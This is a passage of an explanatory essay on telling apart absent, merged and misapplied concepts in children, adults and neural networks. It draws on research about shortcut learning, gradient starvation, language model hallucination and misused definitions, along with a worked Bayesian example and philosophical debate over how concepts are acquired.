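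In the coin task, adding a vector for "more coins in the bottom row" might change the model's answer only because it makes the model more likely to say "bottom". A researcher could check this by asking which row has fewer coins. If the vector represents number, adding it should make the model say "top". If the model still says "bottom", the researcher has changed its choice of word and learned nothing about its concept of number.

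## Why the more salient concept wins, and whether it persists

Interventions can show that a learner has the target concept but answers using another one, but they don't explain why it uses the other one. Psychologists who study adult judgement have an explanation that doesn't depend on youth or ignorance, which *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) calls attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one property of a thing judges a related property instead, because it comes to mind more easily. For example, someone estimating how many long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily they can think of quick break-ups.

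Daniel Kahneman described some of the evidence in his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture. In 1973, he and Amos Tversky wrote a sketch of Tom W., a graduate student who likes order, makes corny puns and has little feeling for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

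The researchers had designed the sketch so that Tom mostly resembled students in small fields. They told the third group that the sketch was based on unreliable tests, which should have led that group to favour large fields. But the third group's rankings of likelihood matched the first group's rankings of resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. This correlation compares group averages, in which individual differences cancel out, so it doesn't show how closely any one person followed resemblance.

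The correlation doesn't show that these students had a concept of probability either. Kahneman argues that they must have had one, because educated people are very unlikely to think probability and similarity are the same. In his view, they understood the question but didn't notice they were answering a different one. McGarrigle and Donaldson explained children's conservation errors differently, suggesting that the child thinks the adult is asking about length. A clearer question should help that child, but someone who substitutes without noticing needs a reason to check the answer.

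Another study in the lecture shows that changing what comes to mind can be enough to change the answer. Students rated how happy they were with their lives and reported how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. The order of the questions is very unlikely to have changed anyone's concept of happiness.

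### Easy features and useful features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. Availability is similar to how easily a property comes to mind for a person.

They generated data with two features. One indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the other, the shortcut, was usually less reliable. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger number before mixing both features into the input. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured the excess:

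shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance on it.

Hermann and colleagues found that networks preferred a shortcut to a more reliable feature when the shortcut was easy enough to extract. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut, while networks with only linear units had little. Lovering and colleagues had found that language models tend to use features that are easy to extract, but had not shown that the ease causes the preference. Hermann and colleagues changed the ease directly and the preference changed with it, although their networks were much simpler than language models.

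They also derived a rule for an idealised network with one nonlinear hidden layer. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product

*a* × *μ*,

where *a* is how much the feature is amplified and *μ* increases with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore wins if its amplification is more than about 24% greater. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference. The difference may be tiny at that point, and the researchers' experiments on depth amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the other feature.

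In pictures, a feature can be more available because it covers more of the image. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable clue. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, making the bird larger or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on conflict items. The length of a row of coins may have a similar advantage over the number of coins, because length is visible at a glance.

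### How an easy feature can starve a better one

An easy feature can also prevent a network from learning a better one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains how. Training changes a network in proportion to its remaining error, so once an easy feature gives the right answers, little error is left to drive learning of anything else. The paper gives the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows can get those moves right without learning chess.

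Suppose a network compares two rows of coins using two inputs. Length is 3 if the bottom row is longer and −3 if it is shorter. Number is 1 if the bottom row has more coins and −1 if it has fewer. In every training picture, the longer row also has more coins. When the bottom row has more, the score for the right answer and its probability are

*m* = 3*w*₁ + *w*₂,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)).

Each training step then changes the weights by

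Δ*w*₁ = 3η(1 − *p*),  Δ*w*₂ = η(1 − *p*),

where η is a small step size. Pictures in which the top row has more coins produce the same changes. The table shows what happens if both weights start at zero. Time is the number of steps multiplied by η, and the last two columns give the probability of a right answer.

| Time | Number's part of the score, without length | Number's part, with length | Length's part | Ordinary pictures | Conflict items |
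|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 90% | 15% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.46 | 4.11 | 99% | 3% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.92 | 8.29 | 99.99% | 0.06% |

By time 10, length has almost eliminated the error. The factor 1 − *p* has fallen from 50% to 1%, so the weight for number hardly grows any more. Number's part of the score reaches 2.18 at time 10 without length, but would not reach that value until about time 290 million with it. Further training makes the network worse on conflict items, because length's part keeps growing faster than number's. Adding conflict items to the training pictures would help, since their error stays large as long as the network relies on length.

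Here the network misapplies the concept of number, because it receives number as a ready-made input but gives length more weight. In most networks, hidden units would first have to learn to compute number. Those units learn from the same shrinking error, so they may never form a usable representation, and the concept would then be missing. Both outcomes seem to have occurred in the experiments where a digit at the top of each picture revealed the answer. Retraining the last layer recovered the concepts of coats and dresses but not those of cars and trucks.

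Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by how a trained network responds to its features. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

where *s*₁ is the strength of feature 1 and *z*₂ is the network's final response to feature 2. In other words, strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They prove that this happens in a simplified, nearly linear network when the two features occur in some of the same examples and feature 1 is stronger.

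### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even if no feature is easier than another, correct answers may not determine which concepts a system has learned. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, explain this for systems in which a network identifies concepts and a fixed rule turns them into an answer. For example, the network might read two handwritten digits and the rule might add them. Training provides only the correct sum. The probability of an answer *y* for an input *x* is

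*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts *c* that the rule turns into *y*. For a sum of 10, there are nine such combinations, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. Training rewards the network for their total probability, however it divides that probability among them. A system takes a reasoning shortcut if it fits the answers as well as possible but has the wrong concepts. Galván-López and colleagues credit this analysis to earlier work.

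A consistent misreading can survive training on many different pairs. Suppose every training pair has one even and one odd digit, and the network reads every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower. It reads 2 and 7 as 3 and 6, which also add to 9. All its training answers are correct. But it reads 2 and 4 as 3 and 5, and answers 8 instead of 6. Pairs of two even or two odd digits are therefore conflict items, and including them in training would reveal the misreading.

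Another remedy is to label a few of the concepts themselves. Galván-López and colleagues gave their system one labelled image of each digit, along with altered copies of that image. The system identified 96% of digits correctly in an addition task, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labelled images. In a task with small Sudoku boards, the figures were 99% and 32%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the labelled images may not explain the whole improvement.

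These systems have a designated place for each concept, so researchers can check whether the network has read a digit correctly. Language models don't, so it is harder to notice when one gets right answers using a wrong concept.

### Missing facts and tempting answers

A missing piece of knowledge and a tempting substitute can also jointly cause an error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that could fit both, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave a certain lecture and belonged to the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten.

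In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. The fact about Einstein is the eliminating fact, because it rules out the wrong answer. The table shows what percentage of the time each model chose the wrong scientist, depending on which of the two facts it got right.

| Model | All questions | Both facts right | Only the eliminating fact wrong | Only the other fact wrong |
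|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less thinking | 23.9 | 19.0 | 41.7 | 34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more thinking | 6.2 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 34.5 | 46.6 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 6.0 | 29.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less thinking | 2.5 | 2.0 | 31.4 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 3.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2, less thinking | 11.8 | 7.9 | 37.9 | 31.5 |
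| GPT-5.2, more thinking | 10.3 | 6.3 | 46.0 | 31.8 |

Errors were most common in every row when the model missed the eliminating fact. A model that classifies both physicists as non-winners has no basis for rejecting Einstein, so any other factor that favors him can decide the answer. In some rows, however, errors were only slightly less common when the model missed the other fact, and each of Gemini's figures in the last two columns is based on 26 to 49 questions.

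Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors were on questions where the model got both facts right when asked about them separately. Lucky guesses on the separate questions probably account for few of these. A model that guessed at random on both would get both wrong as often as both right, but Claude with less thinking got both wrong on only 25 questions. It got both right on 2,233, and still chose the wrong scientist in 424 of those. The models made almost no errors when the prompt included profiles of both scientists, so they could compare the two when given the facts.

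It is less clear what drew the models to the wrong scientist. Hu and colleagues propose that models favour associations that were frequent in their training data, but they couldn't see that data. Their proof assumes that once a prompt has named two candidates, the rest of it doesn't shift the odds between them, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the eliminating fact. Fame doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that more specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, drew the models to the wrong answer, but they didn't measure these.

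Difficulty can also make a model more likely to use a substitute, as the theory of attribute substitution predicts. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with up to six clauses nested inside one another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause. Half describe plausible events, and the other half use similar structures to describe unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model that works out who did what from the structure should do equally well on both.

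Without extended reasoning, the three models tested did about equally well on both kinds of sentence with one or two nested clauses. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and the gap exceeded nine percentage points at six. The models could evidently use sentence structure, but relied more on what usually happens as the structure became harder to follow. (The paper also gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a median gap of 26.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with its detailed results, where Claude's average gap is about eight.)

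When the models had to say what happened as a result of someone's involvement, however, they were right more often about implausible sentences (20%) than plausible ones (15%). Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar associations led the models to the wrong consequence. The two sets of sentences also used different words, and some of the implausible ones are odd in other ways, such as one in which a lion "echolocated" a skunk. Part of the gap may therefore come from the wording.

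Claude's results with extended reasoning are better evidence that it had the target concept, because the same model could mostly recover the structure when it had more time to work it out. On the easiest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, its accuracy rose from 81% to 95% for plausible sentences and from 43% to 92% for implausible ones.

### Childhood concepts in adults

Someone who learns to give the right answer may still have to resist the old one. The psychologist Olivier Houdé argues that this is true of number conservation, where children must learn to suppress length as well as reason about number. In 2001 he and Guichart tested this with a priming experiment. School-age children first compared two rows in which length and number conflicted, then two in which the longer row did have more. They were slower than usual on the second pair, although length now gave the right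 answer. The delay makes sense if they had just suppressed length and needed a moment to use it again.

Houdé and colleagues then looked for signs of this effort in the brain. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging study of Piaget's conservation-of-number task* (2011) compared children of five and six who failed the task with children of nine and ten who passed. Success was associated with activity in parietal and frontal areas involved in number and in the control of behaviour. But the groups were about four years apart, so their brains could have differed for many other reasons.

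*Number Conservation is Related to Children's Prefrontal Inhibitory Control* (2012) found that activity in one frontal region during the conservation task was related to how well children did on a Stroop task, which requires them to hold back a habitual response. Activity in a parietal region was related to how well they could repeat digits backwards. The researchers wanted to show that inhibition is necessary for conservation, but a correlation cannot show that.

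Adults show similar signs. Leroux, Joliot and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 12 adults as they judged rows in which length and number conflicted and rows in which they agreed (*Cognitive inhibition of number/length interference in a Piaget-like task in young adults*, 2006). Leroux, Spiess and colleagues concluded from a later study that adults still need to overcome the childhood bias (*Adult brains don't fully overcome biases that lead to incorrect performance*, 2009). Another explanation is that conflicting rows are harder, and harder tasks usually produce more activity in the brain areas that control behaviour.

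Shtulman and Valcarcel's *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012) reports similar evidence for scientific beliefs. Adults judged statements as true or false as quickly as possible. "The moon orbits the earth" and "The earth orbits the sun" are both scientifically true, but the first fits what children believe, while the second conflicts with the childhood belief that the sun goes round the earth. Adults were slower and less accurate on statements that conflicted with childhood theories, in ten fields including astronomy, evolution and mechanics.

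The paired statements were about similar relationships, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain the delay, though people may have had more practice with some statements than others. In Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*, Shtulman describes scientific knowledge as masking the original intuitions rather than replacing them. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* adds that science students tend to fall back on these intuitions under pressure. If this is right, an adult can have both the scientific concept and the earlier one, so an answer that reflects one doesn't show that the other is absent.

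### Shortcuts after correction

Pezeshki and colleagues tested whether a shortcut remains in a network after training has corrected its answers. Their networks had to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could get at most 75% right. Colour was therefore both easier to learn than shape and a better predictor of the training labels.

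The researchers corrected the networks in two ways. One adds a penalty for large scores to the quantity that training minimises:

(λ/2) × score²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This limits how confident the network can become from colour alone, which leaves some error for shape to reduce. The other method, which other researchers had developed, compares two training sets and favours features that predict the label equally well in both. After training, Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the networks on images with the colour but no digit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

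| Training method | Colour and digit | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Penalty on large scores | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| Comparing two training sets | 67.1 | 49.6 |

A network that relies on colour should get about 10% of the test images right, and one that ignores it about 50%. The two corrected networks did almost equally well on coloured digits, but only the one that compared training sets had stopped using colour. The other had learned to use shape as well, and shape usually outweighed colour when both were present. This second network resembles an adult who gives the scientific answer but still has the childhood intuition. The colour-only test is extreme, however, because those images contain no other cue. The researchers also tuned all the methods on the test images, so the first column may overstate how well the corrected networks perform.

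Longer training on the same data may not remove a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses linear networks and finds that the features they learn fastest also have more influence after training converges. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, but they used a different measure. Neither result shows what happens when researchers add conflict items to the training data.

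The closest recent parallel in language models to the experiments on adults under pressure is varying how much a model reasons before it answers. In Hu and colleagues' study, more reasoning cut the errors of Claude and DeepSeek by more than two-thirds, but it hardly helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse. No model stopped making errors. Madhusudan and colleagues found that Gemini, in its written reasoning, sometimes chose a verb because it made sense with the noun, even though the sentence structure required a different one. This suggests that reasoning can override a salient association without removing it.

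Researchers could also adapt Shtulman and Valcarcel's method for networks. They would measure the probability a network gives to the right answer instead of its speed, because a network usually performs the same amount of computation for each word it produces. For example, after correcting BERT's reliance on shared words, they could compare sentence pairs it now classifies correctly. If BERT is consistently less confident when shared words point to the wrong answer, and the pairs are otherwise well matched, the shortcut probably still affects it.

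## Combining the tests when they disagree

Each kind of test can mislead, so a diagnosis should rest on several. The table shows the test results to expect in each of the three states when a learner gets conflict items wrong.

| Test | Absent | Undifferentiated | Misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the substitute less conspicuous or unavailable | Answers stay wrong or become guesses | Answers may improve, but the learner still confuses the two concepts elsewhere | Answers become right |
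| Teach briefly with conflict items | Slow progress, limited to the kind of problem taught | Slow progress, and judgements of the substitute may get worse | Fast progress that transfers and lasts |
| Probe for both concepts, using conflict items | Only the probe for the substitute succeeds | Neither probe succeeds | Both probes succeed |
| Change one concept in the activations | Only changes to the substitute have an effect | Judgements of both concepts change | Only judgements that depend on that concept change |

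No single row is enough to tell the cases apart. When the substitute is unavailable, a learner with a merged concept may do as well as one that has both concepts, but in a short lesson it may do as badly as one that lacks the target concept.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to combine results that point in different directions:

P(state | result) = P(result | state) × P(state) / Σ P(result | state) × P(state),

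where the sum covers all the states. P(result | state), the likelihood, is how probable the result would be if the learner were in that state.

Suppose a vision-language model picks the longer of two rows as the one with more coins, and researchers run four tests. The likelihoods in the table are invented for illustration. The last column gives the probabilities, in percent, of an absent, an undifferentiated and a misapplied concept after each result.

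| Result | If absent | If undifferentiated | If misapplied | Updated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | | | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| With rows of equal length, the model picks the row with more coins | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 13 / 40 / 47 |
| A short lesson with coins does not help with rows of buttons | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21 / 55 / 24 |
| A linear probe reads number on conflict items | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 17 / 30 / 53 |
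| Adding the probe's direction changes answers about number but not length | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 / 15 / 79 |

For the first result, multiplying each starting probability of 1/3 by its likelihood gives 0.067, 0.2 and 0.233. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 13%, 40% and 47%. The likelihood for an absent concept is 0.2 here because the row with more coins is also more crowded, so a model with no concept of number could rely on crowding instead.

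The leading diagnosis changes twice. The failed lesson favours a merged concept over a misapplied one by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. The probe then favours a misapplied concept by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, which outweighs the result of the lesson.

The final 79% is too high, though, because the last two tests are not independent. The researchers added the same direction that the probe had found. If the probe had picked up the total area of metal in each row, adding that direction might also change answers about number. The last row of the table should therefore contain the probability of the result given both the state and the probe's success. If these probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, the final figures are 12%, 22% and 66%. If the probe's success had guaranteed the last result, the probability of a misapplied concept would have stayed at 53%.

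The answer also depends heavily on how often a lesson fails when the learner does have the concept, which is assumed to be 0.3 in the table. If this rate is 0.1, the 66% becomes 40%, and if it is 0.6, the 66% becomes 80%. Researchers could estimate the rate by building a weak signal for number into small networks and giving them the same lesson.

### The probe succeeds but teaching does not transfer

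With only the second and third results and the same likelihoods, the two tests nearly cancel out, and the probabilities are 40% for an absent concept, 24% for an undifferentiated one and 36% for a misapplied one.

One explanation is that the network carries information about number but does nothing with it. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that such information is not yet a representation. Even a network with random weights has units whose activity correlates with many features of the input. On this view, the network could lack the concept of number even though a probe can read number from it. The other explanation is that the network does use number in some tasks, but length is so much easier to use that a short lesson makes no difference.

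Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, found a related mismatch between what probes could detect in a model and what affected its answers. They made pictures of 18 kinds, each with an invented name. A "dax" consists of ovals with clean edges, arranged horizontally, and the other kinds differ in shape, edge or layout. They trained a linear classifier to name the pictures from the output of each of five image models, then tested the models against conditions for having a concept, drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

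The classifiers named about 98% of new pictures correctly. Probes for shape, edge and layout worked fairly well on kinds of picture they had not been trained on, and removing one of these concepts from the activations mostly left the other two readable. But all five classifiers failed another test. Removing layout should have made them confuse kinds of picture that differ only in layout, and it did not.

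Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may represent "dax" as a whole alongside its parts, so the classifiers do not need the parts. The removal may also have been incomplete, since they report results after removing only the most prominent direction for each concept. When they removed more, accuracy fell for every concept. They used linear methods to both read and remove the concepts, so these tests are not independent either. If a model spreads layout over many directions, that spread can both let the probe succeed and cause the removal to fail.

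Lovering and Pavlick also trained models on pictures where colour offered a shortcut, with 99% of the pictures of each kind sharing a colour. The pretrained models then got about 75% right on test pictures where colour did not indicate the kind, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Lovering and Pavlick point out that one cannot use Fodor's conditions to tell a model that has the right concept but learned to apply it wrongly from one that never had it.

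In the coin task, the deciding test would again be to change the information about number and see whether this affects another task, such as counting. If it does, the lesson was too short or too weak. If several varied tasks show no effect, the concept is probably absent.

### Teaching transfers but no probe finds the concept

With the same likelihoods, the opposite results give 19%, 43% and 38%. The network may represent number in a layer or form that the probe missed. The lesson may have created the concept, as when 16 problems taught Jenkins's network to represent distance. Or the network may have learned something else that transfers, such as a bias towards one answer, which explained part of BERT's improvement.

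Researchers could test the last possibility by including items for which the bias gives the wrong answer. To distinguish the other two, they can copy whole layers of activations between pictures that differ only in number, both in the trained network and in a version saved before the lesson. If copying changes answers only in the trained network, whatever the layer or task, the lesson probably created the concept.

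### Right definitions and wrong uses

A language model can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then judged that the word did not rhyme.

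Their argument is about why exams work for people. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept be a rule that classes every possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions *S* can therefore be enough to show that a person understands, because for every interpretation that people actually hold,

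if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model may have an interpretation that no person would have, which gives the right answers on *S* and wrong ones elsewhere.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 28% of the time. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

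*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling but wrongly halves the other two rates as well. Its more serious objection is that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and the study did not measure how often. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but such examples cannot replace giving people the same test. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

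A correct definition is weak evidence that a model has a usable concept. A model trained on thousands of definitions might give a correct one, say, 90% of the time without a usable concept and 95% of the time with one, so a correct answer hardly changes the odds that it has the concept. The paper's second experiment is more informative. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, less than 2%. When a model correctly rejects its own failed rhyme, it has some usable concept of rhyme that did not control its writing. This resembles a misapplied concept, except that nobody has identified what controlled the writing instead.

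A model can also fail a definition test because it knows the concept well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. In one case, the definition of a standby component omitted the condition that it takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 filled in the missing condition in its reasoning and then marked the incomplete definition as correct.

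### Knowing a trick and knowing when it works

In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three aspects of the same knowledge. Their 4,800 problems concern mental arithmetic tricks, such as working out 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34. The paper calls these tricks shortcuts, but they are legitimate methods. Each problem has a version where a trick works well, one where it helps a little, and a control where it is not supposed to help.

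Five small or older models used a trick in 20% to 39% of their answers to four-digit problems where one worked well. When the prompt told them to use easy calculations and number sense, this rose to 68% to 86%. The models had evidently learned the tricks but usually calculated step by step without that instruction. The prompt also raised the more capable models' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, but the two smallest models gained nothing or got worse.

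The researchers then asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation could solve a problem much faster. The last column is the difference between the first two columns, which is the measure of selectivity used in the car-wash experiments.

| Model | "Yes" when a trick works | "Yes" to controls | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 84% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 79% | 0.04 |
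| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 96% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 100% | −0.02 |

The models hardly distinguished the two kinds of problem, but some of the controls are questionable. One is 47 × 40, which many people would solve quickly by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero, so "yes" seems a reasonable answer.

When asked to write a new pair of problems, one with a trick and one without, the models produced a fully valid pair in only 2% to 24% of attempts. Most of their pairs passed four or five of the six checks. The most common failure was a problem like 4,800 × 2,100, which looks suitable because the numbers are round but is awkward to do mentally.

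The effect of the prompt suggests that the models misapply step-by-step calculation where they could use a trick. Their judgements and the problems they write suggest that they lack a concept of what makes a trick work. Both can be true, because carrying out a method takes less understanding than recognising when it applies.

### Can a learner acquire a wholly new concept?

Teaching is a useful test only if a learner can lack a concept and then learn it, which Fodor denied. He summarised his argument at a symposium that Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) published as *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. In its original form, it has three steps:

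1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and confirming it.
2. A learner needs basic concepts to form any hypothesis, so they cannot learn the basic ones this way.
3. Most concepts are basic, meaning that they are not built out of others.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts. Fodor later thought he could drop the third step. To learn "bachelor", a child must confirm that it means an unmarried man. But a child who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept. He did not conclude that all concepts must be innate, since experience might trigger some of them without learning.

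If he is right, a successful lesson can trigger a concept or show the learner where to apply one they already have, but it can't teach a new one. This goes much further than Gelman's claim that many training studies uncover an existing capacity.

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, rejects the first step, arguing that much learning involves no hypothesis, as when someone memorises a phone number or an animal avoids a food that once made it sick. Carey also argues that learners can acquire new basic concepts as well as combine old ones. One way is bootstrapping, in which a learner first acquires a set of symbols with little meaning and then uses other knowledge to interpret them. For example, a child learns the counting words as a list, then notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object to a small set. Margolis and Laurence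 (2011), in *Beyond the Building Blocks Model*, agree that people can learn new basic concepts, but add that bootstrapping is not a single process and is not the only way to learn them.

Even hypothesis testing may not be circular. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) argues that a learner who generates hypotheses at random may hit on one by luck, without yet having a standing ability to think of it.

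Shea's reply to Fodor draws on neural networks. NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to turn written English into sounds. Before training, its hidden units correlated with many features of the text, but no pattern stood for vowels or consonants. After training, its hidden activations formed separate groups for the two, and the later part of the network used this distinction to choose sounds. Training only adjusted connections to reduce errors and never involved testing the hypothesis that a letter was a vowel, so the network did not need the concept beforehand. Shea thinks that the child's step from counting words to numbers is also not an inference from what the child could already represent.

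A defender of Fodor can answer that the network's design fixed every setting of the connections that training could reach, so training merely selected one. The philosopher Georges Rey similarly distinguishes between the concepts a person possesses, which include all those they could ever use, and the concepts available to them now. Carey objects that everyone would then possess the concept of a quark at birth. The diagnosis of an absent concept is about what a learner can use now, so it still holds even if Rey is right about possession.

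### Concepts that nobody thought to test for

All three diagnoses assume that researchers have correctly identified the target and the substitute. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, gives a reason to doubt this for neural networks. He requires a concept to be fairly stable, open to revision and usable in new combinations. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat might meet these conditions. He argues that networks instead have proxies, internal structures that serve many of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that show they are not concepts.

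Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Boge worries about the reverse case, in which a network succeeds by using features that really predict the answer but for which people have no concept. His main examples come from science. One is AlphaFold2, a Google system that predicted the shapes of about two-thirds of the proteins in a 2020 test as accurately as experiments could measure them, but did not directly explain how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

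In the coin task, a network might rely on a property of the picture other than number or length that tracks both. The worked example left out this possibility. Suppose we add it as a fourth state, as likely at the start as each of the others, and give each of the four results a probability of 0.5 under it. The probability that number is present but misapplied falls from 66% to 49%, and the new state gets 26%. More tests for number and length would not identify the unknown property. Methods that look for features without using labels might suggest what it is, though researchers would still have to recognise it.

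### Possession as a matter of degree

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) questions the idea that a learner either has a concept or does not. Fierljeppen is a Dutch sport in which people jump onto a pole standing in a canal and try to land as far as possible on the other side. Someone who has just read that sentence has some concept of fierljeppen, but much less of one than a competitor. The paper proposes using information theory to measure such differences.

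Several results from networks fit this view. The balance-scale network responded to distance a little before distance could change its answers, and the number of bits a probe needs is already a measure of degree. The coin task shows what a graded diagnosis could look like. Suppose a network's score on a conflict item is *N* − *L*, where *N* is the contribution of number and *L* that of length, and the answer is right when the score is positive. If an intervention removes a share *r* of length's contribution, the answer becomes right when

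(1 − *r*)*L* < *N*, or *r* > 1 − *N*/*L*.

Let *L* be 2. If *N* is 0.5, the researchers must remove more than 75% of length's contribution, and if *N* is 0.1, more than 95%. If *N* is 0, no amount is enough. All three networks give the same wrong answer at first. (A network with an *N* of 0 here might still use number when counting.)

If having a concept is a matter of degree, asking whether BERT lacks a concept of who did what in passives is less useful than asking how strongly it represents this, which tasks the representation affects, and how many conflict items it would take to outweigh word overlap. Concepts can also be merged to different degrees. In Llama, the direction for giving in on facts had some effect on giving in on opinions, and vice versa, but each direction had much less effect on the other behaviour than on its own.

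Grading does not settle what belongs to a concept. Carey's précis distinguishes what gives a concept its meaning from what a person believes about the things it refers to. A child who thinks Styrofoam weighs nothing may have a false belief about weight or a different concept of weight, and finer grading would not show which.

Some distinctions are still clear. If a network's activations are identical for a row of seven coins and a row of eight, no change to its later layers can help it tell the rows apart. But if the activations carry even a faint signal for number, changing how much weight the later layers give that signal may be enough.
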